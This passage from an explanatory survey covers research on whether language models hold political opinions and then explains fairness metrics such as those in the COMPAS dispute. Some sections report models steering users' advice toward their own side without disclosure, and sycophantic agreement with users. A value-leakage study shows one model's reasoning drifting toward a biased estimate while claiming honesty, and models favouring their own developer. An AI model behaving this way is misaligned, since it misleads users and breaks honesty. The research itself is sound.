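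Stability also depends on the kind of question. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that GPT-3.5, which had often contradicted itself on the Political Compass, voted very consistently on parliamentary motions even when the wording changed. This may be because a motion proposes something specific, whereas a Political Compass statement such as "all authority should be questioned" could mean several things.

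Other recent results show less consistency. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed models real posts by politicians and asked for the models' stance in three ways: five multiple-choice questions, a reply to the politician, and a comment to publish with the post. Of 2,000 cases from Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, 1,460 had at least four multiple-choice answers that agreed. The reply and the comment took the same stance in 714 of those, so all three methods agreed in just 36% of the 2,000 cases. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna took a consistent side on only 21 of 100 posts from Russia's ruling bloc and 44 of 100 from the opposition.

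Many of Gemma's mismatches were between a neutral answer and a supporting or opposing one, rather than between support and opposition. When Osman and colleagues left out neutral and unsure answers, agreement among its multiple-choice answers rose from 50% to 68%. The posts can also be hard to interpret because they are short and lack context, and many are translated. Larger models were not reliably more consistent in this study, which compared sizes only up to 14 billion parameters. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that larger models are generally more robust but are still affected by paraphrasing and answer order.

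Lopez-Sola et al. and Levy Yeyati et al. both used forced choices, while Osman et al. compared forced choices with free text. A model may therefore give the same multiple-choice answer every time but produce a different opinion in free text.

### People's answers change too

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on wording. Far more Americans say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than say it spends too little on "welfare". People have opinions despite such effects, so one could argue that models whose answers vary with wording may have them too.

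Röttger and colleagues accept that human opinions are partly unstable, but would not expect people's answers to change as much as the models' did after such small edits, though they did not test people. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) included 165 human participants in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* and found that post-trained models, like the participants, were less consistent on some topics than on others. The models, which included GPT-4o, were relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations and answer formats, but less so on euthanasia than on Thanksgiving.

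The objection is strongest for loaded terms. "Welfare" and "illegal immigrants" have associations that "assistance to the poor" and "undocumented migrants" don't, and a person with a real opinion may react to them. The objection is weak for GPT-3.5's reversals between "view" and "thoughts", which mean the same thing in that question. Human inconsistency also doesn't show that an unstable answer expresses an opinion, because some people with no opinion on a question make up an answer on the spot when a pollster asks.

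### How much stability is enough

Someone who holds an opinion can express it more or less emphatically, or decline to comment, without changing sides. But rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't change which side they take.

One reasonable test would put a proposition to a model in ten ways, half of them negated and some open-ended, and require it to take the same underlying side at least nine times. Any threshold is a judgement, but a model that chose sides at random would reach this one only about 2% of the time. A model that agreed with everything would fail because it would also agree with the negated versions. This matters in practice because the Israeli model DictaLM never opposed any political group in Osman and colleagues' results. The model's side should also stay the same when only the user's politics change. Arguments may change it, provided good ones do so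 more often than bad ones.

None of these studies applies the whole test, so they can show only which parts a model passes:

- **Political topics such as immigration.** The three closed models tested by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues kept their side in about 96% of pairs when loaded terms changed, which meets the standard for wording. The open models, at 83%, did not. Both kinds moved towards the user's politics, although a move along a five-point scale need not be a change of side.
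- **General questions about human nature and morality.** Claude Opus 5 passes for repetition and the order of answers, and DeepSeek V4 Flash does not. The 42-question survey did not test negation or free text.
- **Moral dilemmas.** GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash come closest, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open models are far from the standard, even allowing for some misread prompts.
- **Race and homosexuality.** The small open models that Kaur tested held their answers even against opposing arguments, but the same models did not hold firm on punishment or charity.
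- **Some international disputes.** Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tried five prompting techniques on nine models. None of the techniques changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians, but some other positions did change.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large lean left-libertarian overall, and this lean changes less across translations and languages than most of their single answers do. But the lean is an average over dozens of questions, so a user can't predict from it which side a model would take on student debt.

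## Positions that steer a model's advice and writing

A model may give the same survey answer every time without that answer affecting its other responses. If it has an opinion against cancelling student debt, that opinion should also affect its advice to a user who is trying to decide about student debt. Pradhan and colleagues tested this by making six models pick a side on 220 contested questions, then checking in new conversations whether the side each model picked affected its advice.

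There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Three of the models were closed (GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5) and three had public parameters (Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B). Each question had two opposing answers and came in four forms:

- **Forced choice.** The prompt gives both answers and asks which one the model would choose if it had to. The side it favours over six tries counts as its position.
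- **Advocacy.** The user asks for the strongest good-faith argument for one answer, written in the first person.
- **Hypothetical.** The user has been asked the question, leans towards one answer and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice.** The user also leans towards one answer, but now has to act on it. For example, their plane has just landed and they are deciding whether to stand up.

### Own influence and ask influence

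Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to 4 according to which answer it supported and how strongly. Pradhan and colleagues made the score positive when the reply supported the side that the model had picked in the forced choice. If a is the score when the user leans towards that side, and b is the score when the user leans against it, then

own influence = (a + b) / 2

ask influence = (a − b) / 2

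In an invented example, a model picks "don't cancel student debt". Its reply scores 3 when the user agrees and −1 when the user wants to cancel the debt. Own influence is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and ask influence is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The model mostly follows the user, but it shifts both replies one point towards the position it picked.

A model that fully supported its own side both times would score 4 for own influence and 0 for ask influence, which Pradhan and colleagues call conviction. A model that fully supported each user would score 0 for own influence and 4 for ask influence, which they call compliance. If both scores are 0, the replies support neither side.

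In the advocacy form, all six models were close to pure compliance. Ask influence averaged 3.87 and own influence was near zero, so every model can argue for the side it didn't pick. The models differed much more when the user wanted help with a decision. These are the averages for the hypothetical form of the policy questions:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
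| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly argued for whatever the user already thought. Ministral's replies to users who disagreed with its pick averaged −2.74 (0.30 − 3.04), which is fairly strong support for the user's side. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, which is accurate for student debt, where all six of its replies opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Over all 50 questions, though, its replies to users who disagreed with it averaged 0.11, roughly neutral, so it must have followed the user on many of them.

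Every model pushed its own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy questions. But some of these questions aren't very contested. One describes an executive who can secretly access a competitor's confidential information, and Claude Sonnet 5 advised against using it partly because that is probably illegal. Another, about social conventions, takes place on a plane that is still taxiing with the seatbelt sign on. A model that gives both users the same answer to these questions may just be reporting laws or safety rules. Own influence is better evidence of an opinion on a more contested question, such as one about student debt.

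The scores also depend on other language models' judgements, which nobody has yet compared with human ratings. Each form had only one English wording, so rewording the prompts might change the results, as it does in surveys.

### What the models left out

In the hypothetical form, 31% of replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position. The share was 46% when the user leaned against the side the model had picked and 16% when the user leaned towards it. Of the critical replies, 85% did not state any view as the model's own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none.

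The 85% figure combines replies where the user can't see the model's position with replies that state a position but don't present it as the model's own opinion. When Grok opens with "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale", the user can see that it disagrees, but the reply still counts as undisclosed because Grok doesn't present the verdict as its own opinion.

The other kind is harder to notice. A user who thought it unacceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay asked Claude Sonnet 5 for help. The model offered to "stress-test" the view and ended up suggesting that asking is fine if one reads the situation. A user who already thought it acceptable got a similar reply. Both replies favoured the same answer, though they sounded like neutral help with thinking. They scored 2.0 and 1.5 in favour of the model's side, so own influence was 1.75 and ask influence was −0.25.

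Pradhan and colleagues tested whether their classifiers can detect disclosure by running them on the advocacy replies, and the classifiers found a stated view in 99% of them. But the advocacy prompt had asked for a first-person argument from someone who genuinely holds the view. The test therefore shows that the classifiers recognize phrases like "I believe", but not that they detect subtler ways of disclosing a political leaning.

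### When a model gives no verdict

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse look almost identical in the table because both usually declined to reach a verdict on policy. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. A model's refusal to give a verdict is therefore poor evidence of whether it has a position.

Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse conceals strong views while Sonnet withholds weak ones. The conclusion about Muse seems too strong for policy questions. Muse's own influence on these was 0.04 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.23), so its picks had no detectable effect on how far its replies favoured either side, and if they affected nothing else, they were not opinions.

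Sonnet's weak positions are also open to interpretation. Its forced choices averaged 1.96 out of 4 in strength, which the scoring guide would call moderate support, so it usually took a side. Training that makes a model reluctant to give verdicts could also make it hedge when a prompt forces it to choose. Sonnet's influence was slightly but measurably above zero, so it seems to have steered its users at least as much as Muse did, even though its choices were milder.

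### Finding the position in the activations

For the three open models, Pradhan and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a request matched the side the model had picked. On policy questions, the probe for Ministral was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies followed the user almost completely. A probe trained on one form of the questions also worked on the others, and a probe trained on four of the five subject areas worked on the fifth.

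They then used a method called steering to test whether the activations affect the advice. They took the average activations when the request matched the model's side and subtracted the average when it didn't, which gave them a direction. They pushed the activations along this direction at two layers while the model read the prompt and wrote its reply, always against the model's own side.

Without steering, Qwen's hypothetical replies averaged 1.29 in favour of its own side. With steering at full strength, three times the natural gap between the two averages, they averaged −1.76. Ministral's replies also changed sides, but about half were garbled at full strength and had to be excluded. Steering at half strength left 96% of Ministral's replies readable and moved them in the same direction. Muse's replies hardly changed.

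Pushing just as hard in a random direction had little effect. Deleting the original direction, instead of pushing along it, did not change the replies either. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the model stores the same information in several places, so removing one copy makes no difference.

### Does a model "privately hold" a side?

Pradhan and colleagues write about the side a model "privately holds", but when discussing the study's limitations, they explain that "position" means how the model behaves in the forced choice, not a belief. The claim that a model privately holds a side needs an argument, and each part of the evidence has a simpler explanation.

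As with the Political Compass Test, a forced choice can create the position it seems to reveal. The best evidence against this is that the choice predicts behaviour in other conversations. A side invented on the spot would not make the model almost three times as likely to criticize users who lean the other way. The choices were also fairly steady, with only 13 of 1,320 combinations of model and question splitting evenly over the six tries. This evidence is good for the models as a group, but not for Muse on policy. A model could also show this pattern without having opinions. If its training text contains more arguments against cancelling student debt than for it, the model could pick that side and criticize the other more, just by drawing on the more common arguments.

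A general inclination to agree with requests could not explain the probe's result, because every question appeared with a lean toward each side and the probe had to tell them apart. The researchers also kept each question entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so the probe couldn't memorize the answers. The activations must therefore contain something about the content of the two sides. That could still be how sensible or widely accepted each side sounds, which is the worry Levinstein and Herrmann raised about truth probes. A better test would use questions on which two models picked different sides. If the probes detect each model's own position, they should give opposite results for the same sentence.

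Steering has a similar problem. When the user disagrees with the model, the push moves the activations towards the state that goes with agreement, which might make the reply more agreeable without involving any view about student debt. Pradhan and colleagues found that the same push barely changed the advocacy replies, but this is weak evidence against a general effect on obedience, because those replies already supported the requested side almost as strongly as the scale allows. The random push is better evidence, since it rules out the possibility that any large disturbance would reverse the advice. However, deleting the direction changed nothing, so the experiment shows that this direction can change the advice, but not that the advice normally depends on it.

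This evidence suggests that most of the models consistently favour one side of many questions, and that this affects their advice without the user being told. An interpretationist might call that an opinion where the effect is strong, as with Grok on student debt, but a representationalist would first want to know more about what the probe detects.

### Preferences that affect unrelated answers

A model's preference is easier to distinguish from arguments it has learned when the preference changes an unrelated answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, as accurately as possible. In the prompt, the user also said that a bet depended on the answer. In one version, an estimate above 40 million would send money to a bad cause, and any other estimate would send it to a good one.

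In that version, the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning began with an estimate of 54 million and moved to 52.6, 48 and 41 million, with repeated assurances that it was being honest. The model's final answer was 36 million. A small Qwen model also gave an answer on the side of its threshold that would lead to the donation, but it wrote in its reasoning that it was aiming for that result.

In a more realistic test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their own developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

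The giraffe result is hard to explain by how often certain arguments appear in the training text, because charity has nothing to do with the number of spots. The result is better evidence than most that something like a goal can guide a model's answers. But it shows a preference, and few people would dispute that good causes should get the money. Betley and colleagues also inferred some of the values from the behaviour those values are meant to explain, and they don't assume that a model pursues them in other situations.

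### Slant in edited posts

People also use models to rewrite their own writing. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,939 people who wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Readers found the writers more opinionated and more positive when the writers had used AI. The writers objected to many of the changes in how they came across, but still preferred the AI-assisted text.

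In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured whether such changes favour one side. They told nine models to improve social media posts or draft new ones from an argument, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then placed each text on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If a post on feminism went from 0.60 to 0.70, the edit added a slant of 0.10. The main analysis covered only edits that kept the post on the writer's side of the issue, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their views.

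Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic in one set except atheism. Because the set included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, a general tendency to make posts more enthusiastic would explain the shift better than a political opinion would. That tendency would also fit the finding that writers seem more positive when they write with AI.

Across models and topics, the slant in a model's edits correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinion it gave when Tsirtsis and colleagues asked directly. This is some evidence that a single lean affects both. Atheism was an exception: the models spoke favourably of it when asked but edited posts against it. If a person's edits went against their stated view, we would doubt one or the other. The editing results are good evidence that the models slant text, but only weak evidence that the slant reflects an opinion.

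The same study includes a case in which a company's instruction caused the slant. The social network X has a feature that uses Grok to explain posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced it with X's published prompt and tested it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok's comments supported pro-choice posts 35% of the time and pro-life posts more than half the time. One of the prompt's four guidelines was to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. Without that guideline, the same model no longer showed a statistically significant difference, so this result is evidence only about slant.

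A slant can matter whether or not there is an opinion behind it. Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled a network in which people repeatedly adjust their views to the edited posts of others. Suppose everyone gives a weight of λ to their original opinion, and each edit keeps a share s of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with a fixed position. If influence in the network is balanced, the final shift in average opinion is the slant of a single round of editing multiplied by

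(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − s)]

With λ = 0.3 and s = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. It reached 8.9 in simulations on a real Twitter network. Both figures come from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet measured such an effect on a real platform.

### Writing about the Swedish election

For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), a team led by Chalmers University of Technology, collected 148,302 political texts from six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and asked for neutral, positive and negative versions of each text. The models usually argued for or against a proposal when told to, as they did in the advocacy form of Pradhan and colleagues.

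With neutral prompts, GPT mostly wrote balanced texts, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50 of the 107 proposals. No model mostly opposed any proposal, possibly because of how the prompts were worded. The study's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already suggests a side. The five models other than Grok tended to support both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act. These proposals are politically opposed, so the models seem to have followed the prompts' wording more than any view about gender.

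Grok opposed the third legal gender and strongly supported the repeal, so its lean kept the same direction when the wording pointed the other way, which is closer to what an opinion requires. It was also more favourable than the other chatbots to deporting people with dual citizenship and banning burqas in public. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the researcher Moa Johansson connects this lean with Elon Musk's stated wish for the model to match his own politics. However, the study did not test whether Grok would defend these positions or revise them for good reasons.

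The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were numerically closest to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The numerical ranking is also hard to interpret, because a perfectly balanced text has a position of 0 on the study's scale, while a party's position could only be −2, −1, 1 or 2. Balanced texts will therefore be closest to whichever party has the mildest positions, whatever its politics. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against treating these patterns as direct evidence of an ideology, because safety policies and system instructions could also produce them.

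### Answers before the American midterms

The Swedish study used no chat history, but ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations with a user. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested how this memory affects its answers, using the accounts of 160 Americans in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. Each account received the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers.

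In preliminary results, CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that turning on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which is a small effect. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, so the slant came from what the answers emphasized. The direction of the slant depended on who was asking, which if anything is evidence against ChatGPT having an opinion of its own. However, comparing answers with memory on and off can't detect a lean that is present in both.

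The Washington Post tested six leading models on political questions and found that most leaned left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives 93% of the time. Grok also leaned left more often than not, although X's owner promotes it as an alternative to "woke" AI.

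These results differ considerably from the Swedish ones, where GPT was the most balanced model and Grok leaned to the right on migration and gender. Both can be accurate, because the tests used different model versions, tasks and countries' politics. A one-sided answer to a single question shows slant in that answer. To show that the model holds an opinion, the Post would also have to find that its advice and writing favour the same side, and rule out that the evidence on the question favoured that side.

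## The main fairness metrics and why they conflict

A program can treat groups unequally without having anything like an opinion. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It turns answers to a questionnaire on topics like past arrests, work and housing into a risk score from 1 to 10. COMPAS is not a language model, and its questionnaire doesn't ask about race.

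In 2016, the news organization ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the two years after they were scored, counting any score above 4 as high risk. The figures below come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
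| High-risk ratings among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk ratings among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrests among people with a high-risk rating | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row shows. Other researchers added that each score corresponded to roughly the same rearrest rate in both groups.

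*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica assembled its data had raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the last row of the table but hardly changes the two rows that ProPublica's complaint relied on. The two sides mainly disagreed about which rows matter for fairness.

### Metrics that compare groups

Suppose a model screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified applicants in the first group and 25 in the second. The model accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group.

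| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 40 | 20 |
| Qualified, rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 10 | 15 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 40 | 60 |
| All accepted | 50 | 35 |

In the formulas below, A is the applicant's group, Y is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not, and Ŷ is 1 if the model accepts the applicant and 0 if not.

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, holds when the model accepts the same share of each group:

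P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

The example fails because the two rates are 50% and 35%. It would also fail a looser version based on the "80% rule" in American legal writing, which compares the rates as a ratio, because the ratio here is only 0.7.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to statistical parity. If two groups each have 100 people, with 50 qualified in the first and 25 in the second, a company could satisfy parity by choosing 50 people carefully from the first group and 50 at random from the second, even though only about 12 or 13 of those random picks would be qualified. A model that made no mistakes would violate parity, because it would accept 50 people from the first group and 25 from the second.

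They propose equalized odds instead:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 0, the formula compares false positive rates, the shares of unqualified people whom the model accepts. For y = 1, it compares the shares of qualified people whom the model accepts, which is the same as comparing false negative rates. In the example, these shares are 20% and 80% in each group, so it passes both comparisons. COMPAS fails both, which was ProPublica's complaint.

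Equal opportunity requires only the y = 1 half of equalized odds. A bank satisfies it if people who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one in every group, regardless of how it treats people who would default. A model that makes no mistakes satisfies both metrics, but so does one that accepts everybody.

Northpointe's defence was predictive parity, under which a positive prediction is correct equally often in each group:

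P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 2)

The example fails this metric because 40 of the 50 acceptances in the first group are correct (80%), compared with 20 of 35 in the second (57%). The model has the same 20% error rate for both groups, but the second group has more unqualified people who could be wrongly accepted and fewer qualified people who could be correctly accepted, so mistakes make up a larger share of its acceptances.

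Many tools give a score rather than a yes or no. If S is the score, calibration within groups holds when

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

for every score s and every group a. Suppose the model in the example gives a score of 80% to everyone it accepts and 20% to everyone it rejects. These scores are exactly right for the first group, where 40 of the 50 accepted applicants and 10 of the 50 rejected ones are qualified. In the second group the true shares are 57% and 8%, so the model is overconfident about everyone in it.

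*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker definition of calibration: people with the same score must have the outcome at the same rate in both groups, but that rate need not equal the score. Even a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity. If the cutoff is 50%, and the people above it mostly score 60% in one group and 90% in the other, positive predictions will be correct much more often in the second group.

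There are many more metrics of this kind. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Hedden lists eleven and argues that fairness requires at most one of them, calibration. That is a moral claim, which can't be proved or disproved from the formulas.

### Metrics that compare individuals

A company can satisfy a group metric and still treat particular people badly, as the random picks from the second group show. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore start from the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly:

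D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how much they differ in ways that matter to the task. M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, D is the difference between their chances of acceptance. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has an 80% chance of acceptance, the other's chance must be between 70% and 90%.

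A fixed pass mark breaks this rule because it gives someone just above the mark a 100% chance of passing and someone just below it no chance. To follow the rule, the model would have to decide borderline cases partly at random.

Dwork and colleagues call justifying the choice of d, the measure of how similar two people are, one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it, in public and open to revision. Some American colleges add points to the test scores of disadvantaged applicants, which amounts to adjusting d. People who disagree about that practice will disagree about which applicants are similar.

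Dwork and colleagues prove that treating similar people similarly guarantees statistical parity only when the two groups are close in earthmover distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, which Santurkar and colleagues used to compare survey answers. Suppose d is 0 between two qualified applicants, 0 between two unqualified ones, and 1 between a qualified and an unqualified one. The two groups in the example are then 0.25 apart, so a model could treat similar applicants similarly and still have acceptance rates that differ by up to 25 percentage points between the groups.

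Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with a hypothetical version of the same person. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

X is the rest of the person's record, U is the background factors that the record doesn't show, and a′ is any other group. The notation A←a′ means setting the person's group to a′ and letting everything that depends on group change accordingly. To check the condition, a researcher needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how group membership and background factors produce the record. The researcher infers the person's background factors from the real record, changes the group, works out what the record would then have been, and runs the predictor again.

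Removing a protected trait from the data can create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that can't observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer leaves race out and sets prices by the colour of the car, it overcharges people of that race. If it uses both race and colour, and the relationships are linear, the formula can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race, which makes the price counterfactually fair.

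The weakness of counterfactual fairness is that it relies on a causal model to determine, for example, whether an applicant from the second group would have gone to a better school and got better marks as a member of the first. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that researchers must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and what makes one close to the real world. Two researchers who choose differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same decision. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) adds that counterfactual fairness doesn't necessarily produce fairness between groups. Counterfactual fairness is also a stronger condition than getting the same result after swapping the name on an application, because a swap leaves the school and the marks unchanged.

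### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that when two groups have different rates of new arrests, as these two did, the property Northpointe cited leads to the errors ProPublica objected to. The proof uses only the four counts in a table like the one for the applicants.

Let p be a group's base rate, which in the example is the share of its members who are qualified. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of positive predictions that are correct. In a group of n people,

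true positives = n × p × (1 − FNR)

false positives = n × (1 − p) × FPR

Since PPV is the share of positive predictions that are true positives, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing the second line by the first therefore gives

[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

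For the first group of applicants, the right-hand side is (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.2. For the second, PPV is 20/35, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is 15/20, and the right-hand side is (0.25/0.75) × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.2. Both match the model's false positive rate of 20%. ProPublica's counts also satisfy the identity, giving false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only if their FPR or FNR also differs. A tool with predictive parity will therefore generally violate equalized odds. The group with the higher base rate will usually have more false positives and fewer false negatives, as in the COMPAS data.

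Chouldechova illustrates the possible effect on defendants with a simple sentencing rule. If every defendant rated high-risk served 12 months and everyone else served none, Black defendants who were not rearrested would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who were not rearrested (12 months times the 21-point difference in false positive rates). Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false high-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

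The next table compares the original model with three invented ones that screen the same applicants. Each cell gives the first group's figure, then the second group's.

| Model | Number accepted | Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people accepted | Acceptances that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50, 35 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 57% |
| Fewer mistakes in the second group | 50, 25 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 7% | 80%, 80% |
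| Same number from each group | 25, 25 | 40%, 80% | 10%, 7% | 80%, 80% |
| No unqualified people | 40, 20 | 80%, 80% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The model with fewer mistakes in the second group satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity, so those two metrics don't conflict the way full equalized odds and predictive parity do. But under that model, an unqualified applicant from the first group is three times as likely to be admitted as one from the second. The model that admits the same number from each group satisfies statistical parity and predictive parity, but a qualified applicant from the first group is half as likely to be admitted as one from the second.

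A developer may not be able to build a model with every combination of rates that the identity allows. To make fewer mistakes in the second group without rejecting more of its qualified members, the model would need better information about that group. Without it, the developer may have to make the model worse for someone. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that keeping predictive parity while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%. Chouldechova suggests that giving up predictive parity may be better, at least in some cases, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

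### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the trait get the same average score in both groups.
- People who lack the trait get the same average score in both groups.

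The second and third conditions are a version of equalized odds for scores. According to the theorem, all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly, giving 100% to everyone with the trait and 0% to everyone else.

A short argument shows why. Let u be the average score of people with the trait and v the average score of people without it, and suppose that both are the same in each group. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate:

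p × u + (1 − p) × v = p

If u is less than 1, this rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = v / (1 − u)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If u is 1, then v must be 0, and prediction is perfect.

In the applicant example, scores of 80% and 20% give qualified people an average of 68% in both groups and unqualified people an average of 32%, so the second and third conditions hold. But calibration fails in the second group. A developer could restore it by changing that group's scores to the true shares of qualified people, 57% and 8%. The group's qualified members would then average 47%, compared with 68% in the first group.

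Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a tool can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the tool with a human judge would not avoid the conflict.

### When the conflict disappears

For scores, the two exceptions in the theorem are the only ones. When base rates are equal, a tool can satisfy all three conditions, for instance by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but it won't necessarily do so.

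Accept-or-reject decisions allow slightly more exceptions. If each group contains both qualified and unqualified people, equalized odds and predictive parity can both hold only if the base rates are equal, the model accepts no unqualified people, or it accepts only unqualified people. The model in the last row of the table accepts no unqualified applicants, and it satisfies both metrics even though it rejects a fifth of the qualified ones.

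That exception disappears if rejections must also be equally reliable for both groups. The model that accepts no unqualified people rejects 60 applicants from the first group, of whom 10 are qualified (17%), and 80 from the second, of whom 5 are qualified (6%). All the requirements can then be met only if the base rates are equal or the model is always right or always wrong. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) calls an always-wrong model "maximally error-prone".

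Statistical parity and equalized odds also conflict. When base rates differ, a model can satisfy both only by accepting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes its decisions useless for finding qualified people.

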